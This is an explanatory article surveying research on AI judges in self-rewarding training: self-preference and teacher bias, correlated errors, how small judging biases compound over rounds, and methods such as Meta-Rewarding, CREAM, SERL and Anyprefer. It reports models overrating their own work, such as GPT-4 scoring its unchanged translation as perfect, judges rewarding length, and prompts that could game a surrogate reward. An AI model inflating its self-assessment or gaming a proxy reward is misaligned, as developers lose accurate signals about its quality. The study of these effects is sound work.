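Ansari and colleagues also told the judges who wrote each answer on 200 of the questions, and the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If the bias depended on knowing the author, adding names should have increased it, unless the judges had already recognised their own answers by style. The team thinks it more likely that judges respond to familiar style, formatting and ways of reasoning. They cite earlier work which found that judges give higher ratings than people do to text they can easily predict, and a model can usually predict its own answers easily.

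*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own image captions. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images, then scored their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for how generously each model scored and how good its captions were, the researchers found that all 12 favoured their own. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models, which the researchers tentatively attribute to shared components and overlapping training data.

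If judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar, the bias would still affect self-rewarding, where a model compares only its own answers. Some of those answers are more predictable to the model than others, so they would get a larger bonus, and the bias would not cancel out.

### Judges and writers related by training

A judge can favour another model's answers because it learned to judge from that model. Developers often fine-tune a small open model on a stronger model's verdicts, since the small model is cheaper to run and easier to control. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that such judges overrate the stronger model's answers, a problem they called teacher preference bias.

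Researchers trained Mistral 7B as a judge twice on the same comparisons, once with GPT-4 as the teacher and once with GPT-3.5. They tested for bias with pairs that set a deliberately bad answer from GPT-4 against a better one from another model. With one set of training comparisons, the judge taught by GPT-4 picked the better answer 18.2 per cent of the time, and the judge taught by GPT-3.5 picked it 26.9 per cent of the time. With another set, the figures were 25.3 and 31.4 per cent. The judge taught by GPT-4 was more accurate on an ordinary test with human labels, so a developer who ran only that test would have chosen the more biased judge.

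Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so both judges wrongly preferred most of GPT-4's bad answers. The choice of teacher explains only 6 to 9 percentage points of this. The rest may be due to how polished the bad answers were, or to weaknesses both judges shared.

Liu and colleagues then kept only the training examples on which both teachers gave the same verdict. GPT-4's student still did worse, by 5 points with one training set and 7 with the other. The labels were now identical, so the difference must have come from the teachers' written explanations. In one example, GPT-4's explanation gave weight to depth and extensive citations, which are typical of its own answers.

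Using the same model to write training answers and later judge the model trained on them can also distort the evaluation. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other.

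The score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each student wins 60 per cent of the time with its own judge and 40 per cent with the other, the score is 20 per cent. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score over two benchmarks was 23.6 per cent with Mistral 7B students and 27.9 per cent with Qwen 2.5 14B students. For GPT-4o and Llama, the corresponding averages were −0.1 and 1.7 per cent.

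The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama are ambiguous because the method compares the judges only with each other and would miss any bias they share. Li and colleagues also found that the effect grew with the share of synthetic data in training and with how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data. If the two are related, a student model's high win rate may partly reflect a style it copied from the training answers.

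### How often models make the same mistakes

If two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4 per cent of questions. If they make exactly the same errors, both will be wrong on 20 per cent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built their measure of shared mistakes on a formula from research on image recognition:

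$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. For two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If they match on 84 per cent of questions, $k$ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues changed the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model assigns to each option.

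They then had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions. The judges had no answer key, but the researchers knew each model's real accuracy from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of those models might have earned higher marks by being more accurate, so the team controlled for accuracy. The correlation then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge.

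Qwen 2.5 72B, acting as a judge, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent, so the judge had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an AI judge's own mistakes distort the scores it gives. If the judge and the model it is grading give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct, which raises the scores of models weaker than the judge. If the model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge can mark the answer wrong, which lowers the scores of stronger models. In a self-rewarding loop, this second error could hold back improvement, because the model may reject its own rare correct answers.

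Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong model gained more on tasks where the two were less alike. The likely reason is that labels help most when they contain knowledge that the model being trained lacks. The labels in this experiment were answers to questions, but the same reasoning applies to preferences. A judge with the same weights as the model that wrote the answers has no extra knowledge to add, although it may detect an error when reading that it failed to avoid when writing.

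More capable models do not seem to solve the problem of shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measured shared errors on several preference datasets, found that more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors.

### Whether a judge from the same family is independent

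When a developer adds a second AI judge, choosing one from a different company appears to do little to reduce shared mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement between judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs from the same model family averaged 0.30 and other pairs 0.29. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, two releases of the same size, which scored 0.64. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider.

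The five best judges in the multilingual study came from five different companies, yet they agreed with one another (0.46) more than with people (0.28). When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong 69 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent across all comparisons. All five disagreed with the human annotator on 8.9 per cent of comparisons, and in more than half of those cases they picked a winner where the person saw a tie. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge.

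Using a different kind of judge may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which grade against a rubric faster and more cheaply. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. The cause is unclear, but part of the overlap could come from human raters who disagree with each other or follow unwritten conventions.

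A judge's model family still affects which answers it favours. Mikhailov and colleagues found that GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's answers by 11 points, the largest excess in their study, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges were especially generous to weaker models from their own provider. The medical study found a family-wide bias of 1.27 places, but that average includes each model's judgements of its own answers, so it can't show how judges treat other models in their family.

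A judge from the same family is therefore only weakly independent. A judge from another company is more independent, mainly because it is less likely to favour the family's style. When one model writes both candidates, much of that favouritism cancels out. An outside judge then helps to the extent that it catches errors the writer misses, and which company made it is a poor guide to that. Developers can check by testing the judge on that writer's answers to questions with known solutions, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends for every combination of judge and model.

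## What repeated rounds do to a judge's errors, and attempts to correct them within one model

Suppose an AI judge slightly overrates answers that end with a cheerful closing line, which adds nothing for the reader. After one round of training, the target model writes such lines a little more often. The developer then samples new answers from the changed model, has the judge score them and trains again. How common the lines become depends on the size of the judge's error, the penalty for drift and whether the error changes between rounds.

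### How a small bonus compounds

The argument starts from the formula behind DPO for the best possible model under the drift penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling number, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. Now let the judge's score be the true quality of the answer plus a bonus $b$ if the answer has a closing line. Assume also that quality varies in the same way among answers with and without one. Training then multiplies the total probability of both groups by the same factor for quality, and multiplies the group with closing lines by an extra $e^{b/\beta}$. Dividing one group's probability by the other's cancels everything else:

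$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

The odds are the share of answers with the feature divided by the share without it. They grow by this factor in every round if the developer uses the latest model as the reference each time. If the developer kept the first model as the reference and the judge's scores did not change, every round would have the same optimum, and the feature would stop spreading after the first round.

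The table uses made-up values to illustrate two cases in which half of the answers have the feature at the start.

| Share of answers with the worthless feature | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus stays the same ($b/\beta$ = 0.5 each round) | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| Bonus grows ($b/\beta$ = 0.5, then 0.75, then 1.0) | 50% | 62% | 78% | 90% |

The top row assumes only that the judge keeps the same bias, so it applies to a separate judge with frozen weights as much as to a self-rewarding model. When the judge and the model share weights, the bonus can also grow, as in the bottom row. If judges favour familiar text, a model that writes more closing lines may also come to favour them more when judging. The bonus could equally shrink if training makes the model a better judge. In this example, most of the rise comes from repetition and only 8 points come from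 the growing bonus.

With β at 0.1, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a ratio of 0.5 gives a bonus of 0.05. A judge with that bonus prefers the response with the closing line in just 51.2 per cent of otherwise equal pairs, a bias that a test with a few hundred human-ranked pairs would probably miss.

Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the feature should usually spread more slowly than the formula implies. It could spread faster, though, because labels normally record only which answer won. If a prompt's answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bonus decides the label every time.

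The spread also slows as the feature becomes common, because fewer pairs of answers differ on it. Two random answers to a prompt differ on the feature half of the time when half of the answers have it, but only 18 per cent of the time when 90 per cent have it. The feature also becomes harder to remove, because even a perfect judge would have few contrasting pairs to mark.

The same algebra applies to real improvements. If the judge correctly scores true answers higher, true answers also become more common each round, so a model can become more accurate while also learning flaws that the judge rewards.

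### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* contains proofs that repeated self-rewarding becomes stable instead of collapsing. These proofs don't cover a prompted grader, because the reward is the model's own log-probability for the answer. Putting that in place of $r$ in the formula above gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, each round squares the odds between two answers. Suppose a model is asked which planet has the most moons, and it gives the wrong answer, Jupiter, 60 per cent of the time and the right answer, Saturn, 40 per cent. Over three rounds, its share of Jupiter answers rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent.

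The theorem would count this as success, since it defines failure as low confidence. A model fails on a prompt if its own most likely answer, $y^*$, has a probability of at most $1-\delta$, for a small δ. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, the theorem limits the share of failed prompts, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

$$\text{share of failed prompts} \lesssim \frac{A + B}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \quad \text{where } A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} \text{ and } B = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

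- $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the most likely answer.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the most likely answer and the runner-up on any prompt in any round.

The proof assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout and that the class of models in training contains the ideal model for each update. The term $B$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* attributes the method's success to repetition removing the effects of a poor start in this way. A companion result shows that, in the worst case, the failure rate after one round is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$.

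Under these definitions, repetition can improve the bound less than this suggests. Since $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The term $B$ is therefore never larger than $A$, even after one round, and further rounds can at most halve the bound.

The guarantee is also weak for long answers. If a model's most likely answer has 100 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. With the roughly 4,000 pairs in Yuan and colleagues' first round, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ would then be about 3, which is no use as an upper limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. The other factors in the limit might lower it, but the gap γ between two long, similar answers is usually tiny, which raises it.

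The theory gives a reason to expect convergence, but amplification of a judge's errors is also a kind of convergence. In the analysis, the model becomes consistent with itself in the early rounds without fitting any outside preference. The analysis omits the possibility that a prompted judge may detect a mistake when reading it, which could help a real self-rewarding model.

### What experiments over several rounds found

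In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tracked how far models overrate their own work over ten rounds of self-refinement, with the models' weights held fixed. In each round, a model criticised its latest answer and rewrote it, and the team kept the new version only if the model gave it a higher score.

One task was to translate Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, with translations scored from −25 to 0. A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before the first rewrite and after the tenth. The table shows how far each model's own scores exceeded the student's.

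| | Before rewriting | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three. In one case, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as saying that they had developed it. After two rewrites, which mostly changed "at this point" to "presently", GPT-4 had raised its score for its own translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

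The design explains part of the growth. Accepting only higher-scoring rewrites pushes the model's scores up even if the scoring errors are random, because it selects rewrites that the model scored too high by chance. Self-rewarding has a similar weakness because it picks the highest-scoring of several answers.

The models did improve on another task, which was to write a short text using about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 Turbo included every word in about 2 per cent of its first attempts and about 20 per cent by the fifth round. Missing words are easy to spot in a finished text. But the model's estimate of its progress rose much faster than its actual success rate, which then levelled off.

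*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes a baseline in which three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding change the weights of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model.

| Results on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
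| Average length, in characters | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The raw win rate rose in every round, but the length-controlled rate fell after the first round, nearly to its starting point. A developer who watched only the raw rate would have kept training a model that was mainly getting wordier.

The same researchers trained the base version of Mistral 7B with a separate, frozen reward model as the judge. Answers grew 37 per cent longer over three rounds, compared with 24 per cent when the model judged itself. As the derivation predicts, a habit can spread even when the judge and the writer don't share weights. But the outside judge also brought a larger gain in length-controlled win rate, from 10.18 to 15.91 per cent, compared with 10.65 to 10.74 per cent under self-rewarding.

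These runs show how the judge's preferences affect the answers, but longer answers could come from either a steady bias or a growing one. Telling the two apart requires measuring the judge itself in each round, as Wu and colleagues did when they tried to train it.

### Training the judge on its own verdicts

In Meta-Rewarding, Wu and colleagues' method, the model writes answers and grades them as before, then also acts as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own gradings of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. DPO trains the model on pairs of gradings as well as pairs of answers, so its judging is trained too.

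The team started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the team took the answer whose grades varied most and had the meta-judge compare that answer's 11 gradings in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The gradings that ranked highest and lowest overall became a preference pair.

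They also changed how they picked the answer pairs. The old rule was to prefer the answer with the highest score. They instead treated all answers near the top score as equally good, preferred the shortest of them, and rejected the longest answer near the bottom score. With a top score of 5, a bottom score of 3 and the last round's setting, "near the top" means 4.2 or higher.

After four rounds with the meta-judge, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 25.47 to 39.44 per cent, and answers were only 3 per cent longer. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.49 per cent, so about 10 of the 14 points gained came without the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1 per cent with the meta-judge and 27.3 per cent without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

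The judge improved much less than the answers did. The team tested it on 170 pairs of answers from the original Llama model, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. The original model reached 55.95 per cent, which fell to 51.48 after the initial fine-tuning and rose to 57.44 after four rounds of Meta-Rewarding. In a second test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers and GPT-4 checked the choice. Meta-Rewarding was ahead in the early rounds, but by the fourth the scores were nearly equal, at 64.50 per cent for Meta-Rewarding and 64.44 for ordinary self-rewarding.

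The meta-judge's biases grew quickly. When two gradings gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose the grading in the first position 48 per cent of the time and then 88 per cent. After the judge was trained on these choices, the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and says the position bias hindered further progress in the third.

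This is direct evidence that a bias can grow when one model fills every role. The evidence concerns the meta-judge, which had a new task and no outside examples to learn from, so ordinary self-rewarding judges may well change more slowly.

Meta-Rewarding cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If the model wrongly treats Jupiter as the planet with the most moons, it will write gradings that favor the Jupiter answer, and as meta-judge it will rate those gradings as accurate. The length rule works because a program can count characters without relying on the model's judgment, but developers have no such count for factual errors.

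An outside judge is not always better than a self-judge. When Wu and colleagues replaced the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, a larger reward model, the length-controlled win rate fell below its starting point, to 24.63 per cent, after one round. They suspect this reward model favours long answers.

### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Three other methods look for labels that the model gives consistently. One compares two successive versions of the model, another two ways of extracting a preference from one version, and the third many separate verdicts.

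Wang, He and colleagues (2024) compared successive versions of a self-rewarding model in *CREAM*. They argued that self-rewarding forces a model to pick a winner between answers of similar quality, then trains it on that arbitrary choice as if it were certain. They considered their models, of about 7 billion parameters, too weak to grade answers from a prompt, so they used the reward implied by DPO as the judge. This reward measures how much more likely the trained model is to produce an answer than the reference model is.

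CREAM ranks the same answers with the current model and with the one from the previous round, and turns the similarity of the rankings into a consistency rate, $C$. The loss then mixes the label with its opposite:

$$\mathcal{L} = C \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{label}) + (1 - C) \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{reversed label})$$

If $C$ is 1, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. If $C$ is 0.7, training stops increasing the modelled preference for the winner once it reaches 0.7. At 0.5, the two halves of the loss have equal weight and train the model to prefer neither response. Wang and colleagues report that this weighting made the rewards more consistent and improved performance.

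The method works well for errors that fluctuate, such as an arbitrary choice between two good answers. But it gives full weight to mistakes that both versions make, and the two versions are nearly identical. The implied reward is also circular. It favours whatever earlier training made more likely, so a fault learned in one round gets a higher score in the next.

Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, the method in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compares a model's verdict when prompted as a judge with the same model's DPO-implied reward. In ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral 7B, the two gave different winners in about half of new pairs, the rate expected by chance. The method penalizes differences between the two preferences when either is confident, and runs DPO only on pairs where they agree. It also averages over two judge prompts and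 both orders of the answers, and corrects for length.

On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs where the better answer is known, the judges were more accurate when they agreed than either was alone, which supports using agreement as a filter. Training the judges to agree could in principle make this filter less reliable, since they might come to share the same errors. For Mistral 7B Instruct, however, the accuracy of agreed verdicts kept rising over three rounds.

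It is hard to tell which part of the method helped most. The researchers repeated the last round, removing one component at a time. The length-controlled win rate was 18.49 per cent before that round. It rose to 24.92 per cent with the full method and to between 22.43 and 23.84 per cent when one component was removed. Scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, did not change.

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested *SERL*, the most recent of the three, on Qwen3 8B. The model writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, twice in each order, for 24 verdicts in total. Each answer's reward is its share of wins. The judge's reward for a verdict is +1 if the winner also ranks above the loser overall, and −1 if it ranks below. Reinforcement learning then updates the model as both writer and judge.

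SERL compares only answers whose lengths are within about 20 per cent of each other, and gives more credit to shorter winners. Without this rule, summaries grew from around 600 tokens to over 1,000 within a few dozen training steps. When the answers' positions weren't swapped, the judge came to prefer whichever answer came second. The amplification formula doesn't apply directly here, because SERL has no penalty for drift. Without that penalty, a habit can grow more freely, though the short training limits how far.

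The table compares methods by their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Model | Start | Ordinary self-rewarding | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (Meta-Rewarding) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.5% | 35.5% (with length rule) | 39.4% |
| *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models* | Mistral 7B | about 10.7% | 10.7% | 24.9% |
| *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models* | Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.1–23.5% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
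| Ou and colleagues (SERL) | Qwen3 8B | 52.4% | 51.3% | 59.9% |

The Meta-Rewarding row has the fairest baseline, because both versions used the length rule, and it shows the smallest advantage. In the other rows, the new method corrected for length during training, while ordinary self-rewarding apparently did not. For SERL, the researchers also left out the initial fine-tuning that teaches a self-rewarding model to grade. A GPT-4 model picked the winners in every test, so the results can't show whether the answers became more accurate.

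The evidence that training the judge mattered is better for SERL. Its win rate was 59.9 per cent with the judge's reward and 54.5 per cent without it. But this reward could make a consistent error worse. Suppose the model picks the wrong answer, Jupiter, over the correct one, Saturn, in three of four comparisons, and Jupiter ranks higher overall. SERL then penalises the one correct verdict. CREAM would at least treat a change in the model's verdict between rounds as a reason for caution.

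None of these three methods can detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because its judgments then agree perfectly. The methods reduce random noise but not systematic errors, which are the errors that compound over repeated rounds.

### Judging one step at a time

A model may miss an error in a long solution but recognise it when judging a single step. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to mathematics. At each point in a solution, the model writes six possible next steps and compares them in pairs. The step with the most wins is labelled chosen, the step with the fewest is labelled rejected, and the model continues from the chosen step. If all six tie, it goes back a step. DPO then trains the model on the pairs of chosen and rejected steps.

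The researchers preferred comparing steps to scoring whole solutions because, with GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with people was 0.88 for pairs of steps and 0.32 for whole solutions.

Over three rounds of self-judged training with this method, the 7B Qwen2.5-Math model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3 to 55.7 per cent, and the 72B model's rose from 55.9 to 60.6. With ordinary self-rewarding, the 7B model rose from 51.9 to 53.1 and the 72B model fell from 57.1 to 55.8. Since the tests have known answers, a judge's preferences can't explain these gains.

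But the averages give small tests a lot of weight. About four-fifths of the 72B model's improvement comes from two competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 questions. On AMC, the model answered 23 questions correctly instead of 18. On the much larger MATH and GSM8K tests, it gained about 1 point each. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the 7B model, which gained 3.8 points on MATH.

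The judges had most of their skill before the self-training rounds began. Their initial training examples came from a reward model fitted to PRM800K, a public set of human labels for individual steps, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which OpenAI's o1 gave the same verdict. Training on these examples raised the 7B judge's accuracy on 500 held-out pairs from 57.2 to 92.8 per cent. After three rounds of self-training, its accuracy was 92.2 per cent. The 72B judge's accuracy was 95.6 per cent both before and after the rounds.

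The judges did not visibly deteriorate, but the solutions changed. On MATH, the 72B model's solutions went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew from 61 tokens to 97, so the total length hardly changed. The researchers think this shift partly reflects what the model prefers when it judges.

This approach can catch some errors that a model makes often, if checking the step is easier than writing it. A slip in subtraction is a likely example. At least one of the six steps must be right, and the judge must have learned the relevant rule. If the model has learned a false theorem, it will accept each step that relies on it.

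### Pairs with a known order

The methods so far use the model's verdict to pick the winning answer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) instead builds pairs whose likely winner is known in advance. A language model answers a prompt, then writes a related but different prompt and answers that one well. The second answer becomes the loser for the original prompt. For the question about moons, that loser might be an accurate answer about which planet has the most rings.

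The judge writes 15 verdicts on each pair, with its reasoning. The team keeps one verdict that picks the right winner, or drops the pair if none does, and fine-tunes the judge on the verdicts it kept. Each round starts from the original Llama 3 70B Instruct, so habits can't build up in the weights, though they can still pass through the training examples. The method trains only the judge, and partly on another model's output, since Mixtral wrote the answers and supplied the first round's verdicts.

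Over five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3 per cent. Training the same way on human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset gave 87.0 per cent. The gains were smaller on other tests with human labels. Accuracy on HelpSteer2's validation pairs rose from 65.5 to 71.0 per cent, and agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 77.8 to 78.9 per cent.

The label doesn't depend on the judge, so it can contradict the judge. If the judge picks the wrong answer in 90 per cent of its verdicts on a pair, 15 attempts will include at least one correct verdict about 79 per cent of the time, and training will reinforce that verdict. Ordinary self-rewarding or SERL would reinforce the wrong majority verdict.

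However, the label only guarantees that the losing answer addresses a different question. If the normal answer to the moons question is "Jupiter", it still counts as the winner even if it is wrong, and the judge learns to prefer a false answer that is on topic to a true one that isn't. The method can therefore correct a judge's consistent failure to notice off-topic answers, but not a factual error that the writer of the answers also makes.

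Correcting errors that a judge makes consistently requires labels from another source. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues used prompts from GSM8K and labelled the answers using the published solutions. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose from 78.5 to 83.0 per cent, the largest gain on those pairs from any of the four sets of prompts they compared. Even with these labels, the method drops any pair on which all 15 of the judge's verdicts are wrong, so the judge never trains on the pairs that reveal its consistent errors.

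## How Anyprefer adds outside tools and prompt feedback

*Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automatic way to give a judge information it doesn't have. As in self-rewarding, the target model writes all the candidate answers, but a separate and much stronger model judges them and can consult outside tools such as a search engine. The system then rates each preference pair and remakes those with low ratings.

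The team presented Anyprefer at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used it to make a dataset of 58,000 preference pairs. They wanted to avoid the cost of human labels. They also wanted to avoid pairs written by other models, which may not suit the target model, and self-rewarding, which they argue amplifies a model's biases.

### The steps of the loop

1. The target model writes five different answers to a prompt.
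2. The judge model decides which of the available tools would help with this prompt and collects their results.
3. The judge merges the results into one set of notes and discards anything it thinks is wrong or redundant.
4. With these notes, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.
5. As in self-rewarding, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.
6. A language model rates the pair as a whole. Zhou and colleagues call it the reward model, although it is an ordinary language model with a rating prompt.
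7. If the rating reaches a threshold, the pair goes into the dataset. If not, the system rewrites the prompts of both the target and the judge and returns to step 1 with the same question.

DPO then trains the target model on the accepted pairs. The trained model becomes the new target, and the process can repeat. Only the target's weights change, since the judge's weights stay fixed while its prompt is updated.

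The published algorithm repeats steps 1 to 7 until a pair passes, with no limit on the number of attempts. It would run forever on a question that never produced a good enough pair, so a working version presumably limits the attempts.

### One question through the loop

One example, with invented details, is the question of which planet has the most known moons. Four of the target model's five answers name Jupiter, one of them at length and with great confidence. The fifth is short and names Saturn. The judge chooses two tools, a web search and a trained reward model. The search finds a recent page that puts Saturn far ahead and an old news story that puts Jupiter ahead. The story was right when it came out, because Jupiter briefly held the record in early 2023. The reward model gives its highest score to the long Jupiter answer.

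The label now depends on how the judge combines these results. If it uses the dates to rule out the old story, it might score the Saturn answer 9, the long Jupiter answer 3 and the other three 2. The Saturn answer then becomes the chosen one, whereas a self-rewarding model that had learned that the answer is Jupiter would probably have rejected it. But if the judge has also learned that the answer is Jupiter, it may discard the recent page instead. A search therefore helps only if the judge accepts results that contradict what it has learned.

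Better evidence also can't help when all five answers are wrong, because the judge can only choose among them. If the target model gives the correct answer, Saturn, 10 per cent of the time, five independent answers will include it about 41 per cent of the time. In the other 59 per cent of cases, both answers in the preference pair will be wrong.

Rating and rewriting could help here. A good rater would give a pair of wrong answers a low rating, and the system would then rewrite the target's prompt, which is initially just the question. Suppose the new prompt also asks the model to consider recent discoveries, and this raises the share of Saturn answers to 30 per cent. A set of five answers would then include Saturn at least once 83 per cent of the time.

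A rewritten prompt could also give away the answer. If it included what the search had found, the target model could just copy "Saturn" from the prompt. Training the model on that answer, paired with the original question, might still teach it the fact, but the improvement would come from the web page and not from choosing better between the model's own answers.

### Two prompts and one score

With $x$ for the question and $y_w$ and $y_l$ for the chosen and rejected answers, as in DPO, Anyprefer's objective is

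$$\max_{p_t,\;p_j}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y_w, y_l)\big]$$

where the target and the judge produce the pair in two stages:

$$y_1,\dots,y_5 \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x;\,p_t), \qquad (y_w, y_l) \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid y_1,\dots,y_5,\,q;\,p_j)$$

- $q$ is the information from the tools.
- $\pi_t$ is the target model and $p_t$ its prompt.
- $\pi_j$ is the judge model and $p_j$ its prompt.
- $R$ is the rating of the pair.
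- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness in the models' outputs.

In words, the aim is to find the two prompts that lead to the highest-rated pairs on average.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as a "cooperative two-player Markov game". In a Markov game, the players' actions change the situation they are in, and they receive rewards along the way. Here the two players are the target, which writes five answers, and the judge, which picks two of them. Only their prompts can be adjusted, so in effect the players are the prompts. The game is cooperative because both players receive the same reward, the rating of the chosen pair, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

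A shared reward makes it hard to tell which prompt needs to change. A pair may get a low rating because the target model wrote five nearly identical answers, or because the judge ranked five good and varied answers in the wrong order. The rating is equally low in both cases, and the algorithm updates both prompts regardless of which one caused the problem. The judge's prompt also seems to carry over to later questions, so an unnecessary change for one question could affect how the judge scores answers to the next.

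A good pair is one that improves the target model, but testing this directly would require fine-tuning the model and measuring the result each time the prompts changed. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the rating as a surrogate reward, intended to reflect the quality and diversity of the data. On their conference poster, they also list greater difficulty as an aim of the feedback.

A prompt could raise the surrogate score without improving the training data. For example, a rewritten prompt might ask the target model for a mixture of good and deliberately bad answers. The judge could then easily pick the better answer, and the pair might be rated highly. But the rejected answer would contain mistakes that the target model doesn't normally make, so training on the pair would probably improve the model little.

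### Gradient ascent on a piece of text

Zhou and colleagues write the update to the target's prompt as

$$p_t \leftarrow p_t + \eta\,\nabla_{p_t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(y_w, y_l)\big]$$

with a matching formula for the judge's prompt. This is the standard formula for gradient ascent. The gradient, $\nabla$, measures how the reward would respond to a tiny change in each adjustable number, and the update moves each number a little in the direction that raises the reward. The step size is $\eta$.

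A prompt is made of words, though, and a word like "planet" can't be changed by a tiny amount or have 0.1 times something added to it. The formula is an analogy for a procedure in which a language model reads feedback and writes a new prompt. Zhou and colleagues took the idea from two earlier methods.

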